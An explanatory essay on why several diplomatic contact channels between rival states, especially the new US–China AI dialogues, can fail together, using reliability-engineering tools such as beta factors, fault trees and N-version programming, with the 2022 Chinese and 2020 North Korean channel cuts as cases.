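# Common-mode failures in contact channels between rival states, and how to audit AI channels for them

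## What counts as a channel, and when do channels fail together?

A contact channel between rival states is a recurring way for people on the two sides to exchange messages or views, such as a hotline between defence ministries, a yearly round of talks between diplomats, or a standing workshop where scientists from both countries compare results. Governments that distrust each other often keep several channels open, partly so that if a quarrel closes one, they can use another. Having several channels helps much less if the same quarrel closes them all. Engineers who work on reactors and aircraft call this problem a common-mode (or common-cause) failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate parts together.

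Suppose someone with an early flight sets two alarm clocks, both plugged into the bedroom wall. If one clock breaks, the other still rings, but an overnight power cut silences both and the sleeper misses the plane. The mains supply is a shared dependency, meaning something both clocks need to work. It is also a single point of failure, because losing it is enough to stop both alarms. A battery in one of the clocks would solve the problem, but a third clock on the same supply would not.

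Separate channels between rival states might depend on the same thing, such as a visa, a government's permission, a go-between whom both sides trust, or a foundation that pays for the flights. These shared dependencies are hard to spot because dialogues have different names, hosts and guest lists, and their programmes don't list the permissions behind them.

Two delegations have a channel, rather than a one-off meeting, when each side can expect to meet again and knows whom to contact in between. By that standard, some of the US–China contacts on artificial intelligence described below are so far channels in name only.

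### The three tracks

Diplomats sort channels by who takes part. Track 1 is contact between officials. Track 2 is contact between private experts only, such as academics, company researchers, and retired generals and ambassadors. In Track 1.5, officials meet with private experts. The officials often attend "in a personal capacity", which lets them suggest an idea without committing their government to it.

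Private experts can't make promises that bind a state, as officials can, but they can sometimes keep meeting when their governments have stopped speaking. This is the usual argument for funding Track 2. But the track labels describe who attends a meeting, not what it depends on. A professor traveling to a Track 2 workshop may need the same visa as a diplomat traveling to Track 1 talks, and perhaps her own government's permission to travel.

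### What a channel is for

Channels have at least four uses: warning the other side of an incident, explaining intentions, exchanging technical knowledge, and preparing agreements. Chinese scholars touched on all four in May 2026, when the US and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI again. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) collects their views. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, warned that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack. She thought a sweeping cooperation framework was unrealistic and proposed narrower work, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel scenario exercises, and a way to communicate about incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend an existing US–China understanding on human control of nuclear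 weapons to other nuclear powers and develop it into detailed frameworks for assessing risk.

These jobs require different people and different speeds. In Xiao's scenario, a warning has to arrive within hours, perhaps minutes, from someone the receiver believes speaks for the state, and someone has to be available at any hour to receive it. A comparison of evaluation methods can wait months, but it needs the people who ran the tests. Sun's frameworks would take months or years to draft, and negotiators would want a private setting to try out wording they might later disown.

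A set of channels can be redundant for one purpose and not for another. Two countries with ten scientific workshops and one hotline have plenty of backup for technical exchange but none for warnings. Contacts made at the workshops could partly substitute for the hotline. A scientist who knows her counterpart well could phone him at night, and might get through faster than a ministry would. But he would then have to persuade his own government that her call meant something, while officials on both sides asked who had authorised it.

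### Three kinds of joint failure

Several channels going quiet in the same month can have quite different explanations.

When several channels fail together, the reason may be a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables them all. A clear example came in August 2022, when the Chinese foreign ministry called off eight kinds of talks and cooperation with the United States in a single announcement after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

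Or the failure may have spread from one channel to another. Suppose officials walk out of a Track 1 dialogue, and the experts in a parallel Track 2 had been coming mainly because those officials read their notes. The experts are still free to meet, but they have lost their main reason to, so the second dialogue ends too.

Or the timing may be chance: a foundation ends its grant to one dialogue just as the organiser of another retires.

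Asking whether the workshop would have closed if the official talks had stayed open helps to separate these cases. If the failure spread from the talks, the workshop would have stayed open. If a visa ban struck both, the workshop would still have closed, because the ban hit it directly. If the two failed together by chance, the workshop would also have closed, but for a reason of its own, so even removing the cause of the talks' failure would not have saved it.

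Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. Adding channels protects against coincidence, because the odds that all of them will break down at once for unrelated reasons fall quickly as the number grows. It helps little against a common cause unless the new channels depend on different things. Giving each dialogue its own money and its own reason to meet helps keep failure from spreading. A rupture can also involve more than one kind of failure. For example, a ban might close three channels on Monday, and discouragement might close two more by the summer. Conveners, the organisations that invite the participants and run a dialogue, have little incentive to explain publicly why one lapsed, so outsiders may have to guess.

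### The official US–China channels on AI

The two governments held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year they reached an understanding that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, which *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits to the talks. The two sides then did not formally discuss AI risks for two years, so Geneva never became a channel in the sense used here. Contact can lapse without either side ending it, simply because neither schedules the next meeting.

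President Trump's visit to China on 13–15 May 2026 nominally ended the freeze. The Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to establish an intergovernmental AI dialogue, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked the planned talks among the three most important results of the visit. The two sides described the dialogue's purpose differently. Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, while Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had talked before the summit of a "race to the top" on safety, which could cover much more. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

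In September things moved quickly. On Sunday the 20th, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The negotiators kept export controls on chips out of it, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Four days later a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), they held it inside the existing mechanism for trade consultations, during the eighth round of those consultations. ("First" here evidently means first under this mechanism, since Geneva came two years earlier.)

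Xi was in Washington that same week on a state visit, and the White House then announced a regular dialogue, with its next exchange due by November, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House did not define an incident. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), said both leaders had agreed to the term. But days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was still speaking of an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", in the words of Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

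Neither government wants the dialogue to grow into something larger, though for opposite reasons. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. When a journalist asked whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, Guo pointed to the United Nations as the main channel for that.

Bessent gave the fullest American account on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command. He also confirmed that they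 had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He thus assigned three of the four jobs above to this one arrangement: warning, explanation and technical exchange.

How the warning part would work is still unclear. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had not said publicly who would staff the line or what would follow an alert. EconoTimes is a weak source, but the White House announcement was similarly vague. Officials may have settled these details privately, but the public evidence shows only an agreement to have an incident channel.

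Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement, so knowledge of what was agreed depends heavily on the memory of those present.

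UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (roughly, "China–US AI dialogue to begin") gave the 27th as the date of the exchange due by November and reported that the trade consultation mechanism was being used to prepare for it. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on what the two sides should discuss next, still treated the meeting as scheduled for that month. Whether the delegations met is unconfirmed.

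### One roof over several lines

The official channels are less independent of one another than a list of them suggests. They include a dialogue, an incident channel, and summits at which the presidents discuss AI, three of them between May and November 2026. According to UDN, Bessent led the American side of the September dialogue, opposite Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Bessent also proposed the incident channel, and the dialogue is part of the trade talks.

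A dispute over chips can therefore affect most of it, and one is now under way. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's Commerce Ministry, which had announced the first AI dialogue in September, threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Bessent's own department helped draft the latest curbs. By 4 December Guo was warning of a "technological iron curtain", in a statement reported in Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

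Attaching the AI talks to the trade truce arguably protects them more than it endangers them. Both governments badly want to keep the truce, so a dialogue attached to it may have protection that a separate one would lack. The Shenzhen summit went ahead in the same week as the new curbs, and the presidents promised more cooperation on AI. This argument seems fair for ordinary friction, but it is much less reassuring if the truce itself breaks down, and the truce faces a deadline in January. The channels also share a dependency on the two presidents remaining in power. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, as reassurance, that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things."

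### The unofficial side

There are more channels outside government. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, has counted 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West. The better-known unofficial contacts include the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, and the talks on AI and security that the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, has held with Tsinghua University since 2019. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, also convened talks in Geneva in 2023 between staff of Western AI companies and Chinese experts.

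"The West" includes more than the United States, so at most 12 of the dialogues connect Americans with Chinese. The count also doesn't show how many dialogues are independent, since two of them may rely on the same few professors or the same grant.

Still, unofficial Track 2 meetings continued while official Track 1 talks were frozen. IDAIS met in Venice in September 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, when the two governments were not formally discussing AI risks. This is encouraging, but it was a mild test, because officials had let their own talks lapse and were not trying to stop anyone else's.

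Sorted by purpose, the whole set is lopsided.

| Purpose | What the channel needs | US–China AI channels that could serve, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of an incident | Speed, a sender who speaks for the state, someone on duty | The incident channel, once it has staff and a definition of "incident" |
| Explaining intent | Access to leaders, and their trust | Summits; the intergovernmental dialogue |
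| Technical exchange | People who build and test the systems | The intergovernmental dialogue; most of the unofficial dialogues |
| Preparing agreements | Time, privacy, a route to officials | The intergovernmental dialogue; some of the unofficial dialogues |

Embassies and the military telephone link between the two countries could also carry a warning about AI, though they weren't designed for it. There might be a dozen channels for technical exchange, but only one channel was built for urgent warnings about AI, and it may not yet have anyone to answer it.

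The third week of November 2026 was mildly bad for these contacts, with new chip curbs on Monday and a friendly summit on Thursday. In a worse week, the trade truce could collapse, consulates could stop issuing visas, and a ministry in Beijing or Washington could tell its people to stay home. How many of these channels would survive that week?

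## How much does a spare channel help if it shares a weakness?

Suppose n channels share no weakness. Each has a probability p of failing in a given year, and the failure of one doesn't change the probability that another fails. Any given pair then both fail in the same year with probability p², and all n fail with probability pⁿ.

If each of five channels has a probability p = 0.2 of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, all five fail in the same year with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about once in 3,000 years. Two governments with five such channels could mostly stop worrying about losing contact. The channel probabilities here and below are illustrative and not based on data.

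Reliability engineers distrust this kind of calculation. In lecture slides on dependent failures, Zio (2025) warns that ignoring such failures makes a system look far safer than it is. One of his examples is the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which burned the cables of several safety systems that were supposed to back each other up.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest correction splits each channel's failure probability into two parts. A fraction β, the beta factor, comes from causes that make all the channels fail together, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes that affect one channel alone. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* describes the same split for machine parts, where typical shared causes include vibration, contaminants and improper maintenance.

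All n channels can now fail in two ways. Either the shared cause strikes, with probability βp, or each channel happens to fail for its own reasons, with probability ((1 − β)p)ⁿ. Adding the two gives

P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The sum is slightly too high, because it counts twice the rare years in which both things happen.

With p = 0.2, n = 5 and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.02 and the separate part is 0.18⁵, or about 0.0002. The total is about 0.020, so the governments should expect to lose all contact about once in 50 years, compared with once in 3,000 if the channels failed independently. Sharing a tenth of each channel's risk therefore makes the whole set more than 60 times as likely to fail.

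| Number of channels | All fail, β = 0 | All fail, β = 0.1 | All fail, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.052 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.00032 | 0.020 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.020 | 0.10 |

The second and third channels help in every column. After that, extra channels barely lower the risk unless β is zero, because the shared part of the risk, βp, doesn't depend on n. At β = 0.1, going from five channels to ten lowers the risk by about 1 per cent, while keeping five channels and halving β to 0.05 lowers it by half.

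To compare sets of channels, it helps to ask how many independent channels would give the same protection. Call that number m. It satisfies pᵐ = P(all fail), so

m = ln P(all fail) / ln p

Five channels at β = 0.1 are worth about 2.4 independent ones, and ten are worth hardly more. The equivalent number of independent channels, m, can't exceed 1 + ln β / ln p, however many channels the two sides add. That limit is 2.43 in this example. At β = 0.5 it falls to 1.43, so even ten channels protect contact less well than two independent ones.

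A sixth channel independent of the other five would raise m from 2.4 to 3.4 and cut the risk of total silence from 0.020 to 0.004. Adding channels that share the old weakness could not do this, however many were added.

### Finding what the channels share

The beta factor combines the effects of everything the channels share into one number, so it doesn't show what to fix. Engineers draw a fault tree to find that out. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised the method in 1962 to study the launch controls of the US Minuteman missile. The analyst starts with the event to avoid and works down through its possible causes, joining them with AND where all of them must occur to cause the event and with OR where any one is enough.

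Suppose two countries have three channels:

- a workshop, which needs visas and a foundation's grant
- a summer school, which needs visas and a host university
- a monthly video call, which needs a platform that both countries allow, and interpreters whom the same foundation pays.

Contact ends only if the workshop, the school and the call all fail. Each fails if it loses either of the two things it needs.

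No single loss ends contact here. If consulates stop issuing visas, the call continues, and if the foundation withdraws, the school continues. But some pairs of losses are enough to end contact: visas and the platform, visas and the grant, or the grant and the university. Each pair is a minimal cut set, meaning a group of losses that together cut every channel, but wouldn't if any one of them were left out. Losing the visas, the grant and the platform would also end contact, but that group isn't minimal, because losing the visas and the grant is enough.

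Suppose each of the four losses has a probability of 0.1 a year, independently of the others. Each channel then fails with probability 0.19. If the channels failed independently, the probability of losing all three would be 0.19³, or about 0.007. The tree gives 0.028, four times as much, because two channels depend on the visas and two on the grant. The tree also shows that moving the summer school to a country that neither side needs a visa to enter would reduce the risk to 0.011, because two of the three pairs of losses would no longer be enough to close every channel.

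But suppose one ministry has to approve all three activities and withdraws its approval with probability 0.1. The risk of losing all three rises to about 0.125, mostly because of the ministry. Its approval is a single point of failure, or a minimal cut set of size one. Moving the summer school now makes little difference, and a fourth channel would help only if the ministry had no say over it.

A fault tree can include only what the analyst knows about, and this has caused trouble for telephone and internet companies. A customer who needs uninterrupted service buys a backup line, often from a second company. But these companies lease space from each other, so lines from two companies may run through the same duct. Network engineers use the term "shared-risk link group" for a set of links that one event can break together. They label every link with its groups, and their software looks for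 a backup route that shares no labels with the main one.

On 18 July 2001 a freight train derailed and caught fire in the Howard Street tunnel under Baltimore. The fire damaged fibre-optic cables that several companies had run through the tunnel, slowing internet traffic well beyond the city. A customer with a main line from one of those companies and a backup from another could have lost both. The labels would have shown this risk only if somebody had recorded where the cables ran.

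### Twenty-seven programs

Separate channels might fail together even when they share no duct, ministry or funder. The best evidence comes from software. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If one of three programs is wrong, it does no harm as long as the other two are right. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner, with a backup procedure for when they disagreed.

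The method depends on separate authors making separate mistakes. John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California at Irvine tested this in 1984 and published the results in a 1986 journal article, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at the two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

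Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was wrong on fewer than 1 per cent of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

In the preliminary analysis, all the common faults appeared at both universities, so shared lectures probably don't explain why students made the same errors. The program written by the group's most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with other people's programs.

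Some of the mistakes are understandable. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one program tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking only for an angle of zero, although an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggested that compilers and tests catch random slips but leave behind misunderstandings, which people are more likely to share.

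Redundancy still reduced failures substantially. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 700 per million inputs for a single program and 40 per million for a vote among three. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for the vote would have been roughly one per million.

They wrote the reply because Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of the method, and three of his former students had attacked the experiment for about five years. The reply quotes their complaints about a "casual programming process", too little testing and a problem too small to allow much variety. The critics also said that a more disciplined experiment of their own had come out differently, with only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance.

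Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because a vote fails when two programs are wrong on the same input. In their own data, quite different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs, had caused this. They found no sign that the Los Angeles group had tested for independence. The group's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ.

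Knight and Leveson seem to have been right on the narrow question of independence. A team led by NASA's Langley Research Center collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities and, by Knight and Leveson's account, reached the same conclusion. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) published that work as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Their co-authors included both Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics. It is less certain how far the result extends. The programs were short, students wrote them, and Knight and Leveson said they didn't know whether other applications would behave the same way.

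Programmers are trying the method again now that AI models have made code easy to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). If one model writes all the versions, they share an author, which the students' programs did not.

Diplomatic channels can fail together because some situations are hard for all of them. Suppose that in four years out of five relations are calm and each channel fails with probability 0.05, while in the fifth year there is a crisis and each fails with probability 0.8. The average p is still 0.2. Suppose also that the channels share no visa, funder or ministry, and fail independently within any year. The probability that five channels all fail is then 0.2 × 0.8⁵, plus a negligible amount from the calm years, or about 0.066. This is about 200 times the 0.00032 from the simple calculation, and more than three times the figure for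 β = 0.1. A list of shared dependencies would not reveal this risk, because the channels have nothing in common except their exposure to the same crises.

### Beta values from nuclear plants

The nuclear industry has tried harder than most to measure β. Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of failures at American nuclear plants for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives a general estimate for two components that back each other up. When there is a failure in the pair, the probability that a shared cause has disabled both is 0.02. That estimate uses operating data from 1997 to 2015, while data from 1991 to 2005 had given 0.04.

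Even if β were only 0.02, the five channels would all fail with probability 0.0043, about 13 times the probability if their failures were independent.

The estimates for particular kinds of equipment, updated with data from 2006 to 2020, also look small.

| Pair of components | Estimated β | Shared-cause events behind it |
|---|---|---|
| High-voltage circuit breakers (failing to open or close) | 0.005 | 0 |
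| Battery chargers | 0.008 | 2 |
| Batteries | 0.014 | 1 |
| Reactor trip breakers | 0.016 | 0 |

The last column is a reason for caution. The reactor trip breakers, which cut power to the control rods so that the reactor shuts down, had no shared-cause failures in those 15 years and only about seven separate ones. Their 0.016 is therefore mostly the industry-wide 0.02, adjusted slightly downward. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recorded shared-cause events fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. The decline is good for the plants but makes β harder to estimate.

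The values also depend heavily on the equipment and the cause. Ma and colleagues found that the starting estimates for strainers, which filter debris out of a plant's water, were two to three times as high as the general ones, as one would expect of parts that often sit in the same dirty water. Environmental causes, such as fire, heat or debris, were also two to three times as likely as the average cause to disable both components in a pair. Buying the two components from different manufacturers only partly solves the problem. The NRC notes that backup diesel generators of different designs probably still share an environment and a maintenance routine.

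The beta-factor model somewhat understates the value of extra channels, at least against shared causes that strike unevenly, such as a visa ban that closes four channels but leaves a fifth open. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, the model assumes that a shared cause stops every component in the group, when real ones often miss some. In groups of three, Ma and Kvarfordt put the probability that a shared cause disables exactly two components at 0.014, and all three at 0.005.

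The 0.02 figure also leaves out some shared failures that matter for diplomacy. The database does not count a failure as common-cause if it began in equipment outside the components, so two pumps that stop because they lost the same power supply would not qualify. Analysts put a dependency like that into the fault tree and use β for the shared causes they can't list individually. Many of the shared dependencies of diplomatic channels, such as a visa or a ministry's approval, are like the power supply. The nuclear values don't measure how common such dependencies are, and a β for diplomacy that included them could be far higher.

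### Governments choose what to cut

A bigger problem with applying these numbers to diplomacy is that a government usually suspends a dialogue deliberately, and may have considered which other dialogues to keep. The numbers come from machine failures, and the nuclear classification of causes includes people only through accidents, poor maintenance and bad procedures.

A government that wants to show anger will cut channels that the other side and the public can see, as China did after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Closing a line that nobody knows about sends no public signal, and the government may need that line once it has closed the others. The visible channels then fail together, while the discreet one becomes less likely to be cut. The beta-factor model can't describe such a case. If a government with two channels always keeps one open, the probability that both fail together is zero, compared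 with 0.04 if they failed independently.

The government may instead want isolation, for example to keep its own experts away from foreigners. It will then look for any channels that remain, and a new one is just one more to close. A single decision could end all the channels, even if they have different hosts, funders and meeting places.

An outsider would find it hard to tell in advance which kind of government or quarrel they faced. Suppose nine ruptures in ten are displays of anger that leave the discreet channel open, and one in ten is an attempt at isolation that closes every channel. Someone who had watched a few ruptures would probably have seen only the first kind and would conclude that contact always survives. The long-run average β would be too high for the nine and much too low for the tenth. No single value fits every rupture, because β depends on what the government is trying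 to do.

Choice also affects p. A government with ten channels can suspend three to make a point and still have seven, while a government with only one has more reason to keep it open. Adding channels may therefore make each one more likely to be suspended in an ordinary quarrel, even as it makes complete silence less likely. Pumps differ in this respect, because installing a second one doesn't make the first more likely to break.

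Researchers probably can't measure directly how much a spare channel helps when it shares a weakness. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when software must be extremely reliable, testing can't show that separately written versions fail independently, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. They were writing about programs that a computer can run a million times, whereas researchers studying rival states have only a handful of ruptures per generation, each with different leaders and a different quarrel.

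So any precise β for a set of diplomatic channels would be a guess. The fault tree applies much better to diplomacy because it records what each channel needs, which can be known without knowing how often each need goes unmet. A government can close a channel only by taking away something the channel needs. If every channel needs the same approval, whoever controls that approval can end all contact with one decision. How likely they are to do so depends more on their motives than on any past failure rate, because an official who wants to end contact can look for a single point of failure that a machine would hit only by chance.

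## Can one government close every channel at once?

Nancy Pelosi left Taiwan on 3 August 2022. Two days later the Chinese foreign ministry published a list of eight countermeasures. It cancelled three military dialogues with the United States:

- talks between theatre commanders, the officers who run each side's forces in the western Pacific
- the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, a yearly meeting of defence officials
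- meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, where the two militaries go over dangerous encounters at sea and in the air.

China also suspended cooperation in five other areas: sending home illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, drugs and climate change. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) gives Pelosi's visit as the reason for all eight measures.

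None of the eight activities had anything to do with the visit, and the American officials who ran them could not have stopped it. Yet a climate negotiator and a naval officer lost contact with their Chinese counterparts on the same day. An engineer looking for shared weaknesses that July would have found that the eight had different staff and subjects and were spread over several ministries, but the leadership in Beijing could stop them all with one announcement.

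Shattuck (2026), in *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan*, calls this "linkage", a practice he traces to the Nixon administration, which made progress with the Soviet Union on one issue depend on Soviet conduct elsewhere. He argues that Beijing targeted things the Biden administration badly wanted, such as Chinese help against fentanyl, because losing them would hurt Washington more than Beijing. If so, a channel that one side values much more than the other is an obvious target. But China's reaction was fairly muted when an earlier Speaker, Newt Gingrich, visited Taiwan in 1997.

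### How the eight came back

Climate talks returned first. In November 2022, days after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali, the US envoy John Kerry confirmed to CNN (2022) that formal negotiations had restarted. The military talks stayed suspended for another year, until the two presidents met at Woodside, California. The policy talks resumed at the Pentagon in January 2024 (Kuramitsu, *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*, 2024). The maritime meetings followed in April and the theatre commanders spoke in September, according to Global Times' *Theater commanders of Chinese, US militaries hold talks* (2024). The Woodside summit also led to a working group on drugs, which started in January 2024 (White House, *Readout of the U.S.-PRC Bilateral Counternarcotics Working Group Inaugural Meeting*, 2024). Cooperation on migration resumed in 2024 as well (ABC News, *US deports 116 Chinese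 migrants in first 'large' flight in 5 years*).

| What China stopped in August 2022 | Its word for it | Restart |
|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | Suspended | November 2022 |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Cancelled | January 2024 |
| Counternarcotics | Suspended | January 2024 |
| Repatriation of illegal immigrants | Suspended | First half of 2024 |
| Military maritime meetings | Cancelled | April 2024 |
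| Theatre commanders' talks | Cancelled | September 2024 |
| Legal assistance in criminal cases | Suspended | Unclear |
| Transnational crime | Suspended | Unclear |

The words "cancelled" and "suspended" were a poor guide to how long talks would stop. Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Freezes out Pentagon, Sustains Military-to-Military Relations with U.S. Allies* quotes a Chinese military researcher who took cancellation to mean that the talks could not resume. All three cancelled talks did resume, one in the same month as the "suspended" work on drugs.

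The presidents' meetings mattered more, since both waves of reopening followed one. The officials who ran the channels could not restart them alone, so the channels shared a dependency in recovery as well as in failure. Even with the presidents' approval, the theatre commanders took another ten months to talk. The first government talks on AI, in Geneva, also came out of the Woodside summit.

### Lines that stayed open and went unanswered

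The August list did not mention trade, embassies, unofficial meetings or top-level military hotlines. South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi's Taiwan trip* reported that direct lines between the defence ministers and between the chiefs of staff still existed. According to Xue (2022), *US, China Trade Accusations Over Beijing's Military Action Around Taiwan*, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted four high-level channels that were "possibly still functioning": those between the presidents, their senior foreign-policy aides, the defence ministers and the military chiefs.

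The word "possibly" was justified, because Chinese officers had already ignored several calls from the Pentagon that week. The Pentagon's annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2023), says that China refused calls from the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in August 2022, and refused the chairman again in December. It records no regular military dialogue in all of 2022.

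The best-known refusal came in February 2023, after American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon on Saturday the 4th. The Pentagon immediately asked for a call between Austin and the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China declined, according to a Pentagon statement reported by CNN (2023). The Chinese defence ministry confirmed that it had turned the call down, although people often describe the call as unanswered. The Washington Times (2023) quoted the ministry's spokesman, Tan Kefei, as saying that by using force the United States had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Requiring such an atmosphere would rule out calls in most situations where a crisis line is needed.

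The two governments had set up the Defense Telephone Link for crises, and the equipment presumably worked. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now studies AI dialogues, warned in September 2026 that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way during a politically sensitive incident. Staffing the new incident channel would not remove this risk, because someone in Beijing did receive Austin's request and the leadership refused it. A fault tree for any official line therefore needs to include the receiver's willingness to answer, and several lines to the same military may all depend on it.

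Pelosi's visit can't explain all of the silence. China had cancelled a theatre commanders' call in July, before she arrived, and had postponed another defence dialogue indefinitely in 2020. An American official quoted in Inquirer's *The China-US military chill* said China had declined or ignored more than a dozen requests to talk since 2021. China gave other reasons, including Washington's refusal to lift its sanctions on Li Shangfu, who succeeded Wei as defence minister in 2023. Because the channels were already in poor condition before the August announcement, it is hard to say how many would have lapsed anyway.

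Some contact also continued. Austin and Wei met in Cambodia in November 2022. In April 2023, the Chinese military asked for American help getting its diplomats out of Khartoum during the fighting there, and the Pentagon sent evacuation routes. China could still reach the Pentagon when it wanted something, so the channels failed mostly when the United States tried to reach China.

### When North Korea cut everything

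North Korea went further in June 2020, announcing that from noon on the 9th it would cut all its lines to South Korea, including the military lines, the line through a joint liaison office and the hotline between the leaders' offices. It gave as its reason that defectors in the South had been sending propaganda leaflets across the border. A week later the North blew up the liaison office.

The lines reopened in July 2021, but the North stopped answering two weeks later over American and South Korean military exercises. They reopened that October. On 7 April 2023, the North stopped answering both the liaison line and the military line, this time without an announcement, and it was still not answering two years later.

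South Korean officials noticed the silence on the first day because the two sides made routine calls at fixed times every morning and afternoon. At first they could not rule out a technical fault, but the loss of two lines at once, followed by days of silence, suggested a deliberate decision. The American and Chinese defence ministers have no such daily test, because they use their line only when one of them asks for a call. The side asking may therefore not discover that the line is useless until the middle of a crisis.

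Even North Korea left one telephone line working, the one at Panmunjom between its army and the United Nations Command, the American-led force that oversees the 1953 armistice. The two sides used it in July 2023 after an American soldier ran across the border. North Korea's quarrel was with the South, and this line was part of its relationship with the Command. China made a similar distinction after August 2022. While it refused American calls, its military kept up talks with Australia and the European Union, and it completed a direct telephone link with Japan, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

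North Korea also closed unofficial channels to the South in January 2024, when it dissolved the bodies that ran its civilian exchanges. Religious groups, unions and aid organisations in the South lost their partners at the same time, because those partners had always been arms of the North Korean state. South Koreans also have to notify their own government before contacting people in the North, so even a private exchange involves both governments.

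### How far unofficial channels escape

Unofficial US–China talks did better. Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told NPR in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that after the military talks stopped, "we floated some ideas" at Track 2 meetings about what resumed military contact might look like, including which level of officials would meet and what they would discuss. The administration then took the results back to formal channels and negotiated the reopening.

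So at least some unofficial channels survived the loss of the official ones and helped to repair them. This is probably the best evidence for funding Track 2. But Beran's account also shows that those meetings were closely tied to government. Her ideas were worth discussing because the Chinese participants could tell that they came from the White House, and because someone on the Chinese side could take them to people with authority. A dialogue without those connections might have been harder to disrupt, but it could not have helped to repair the official channels.
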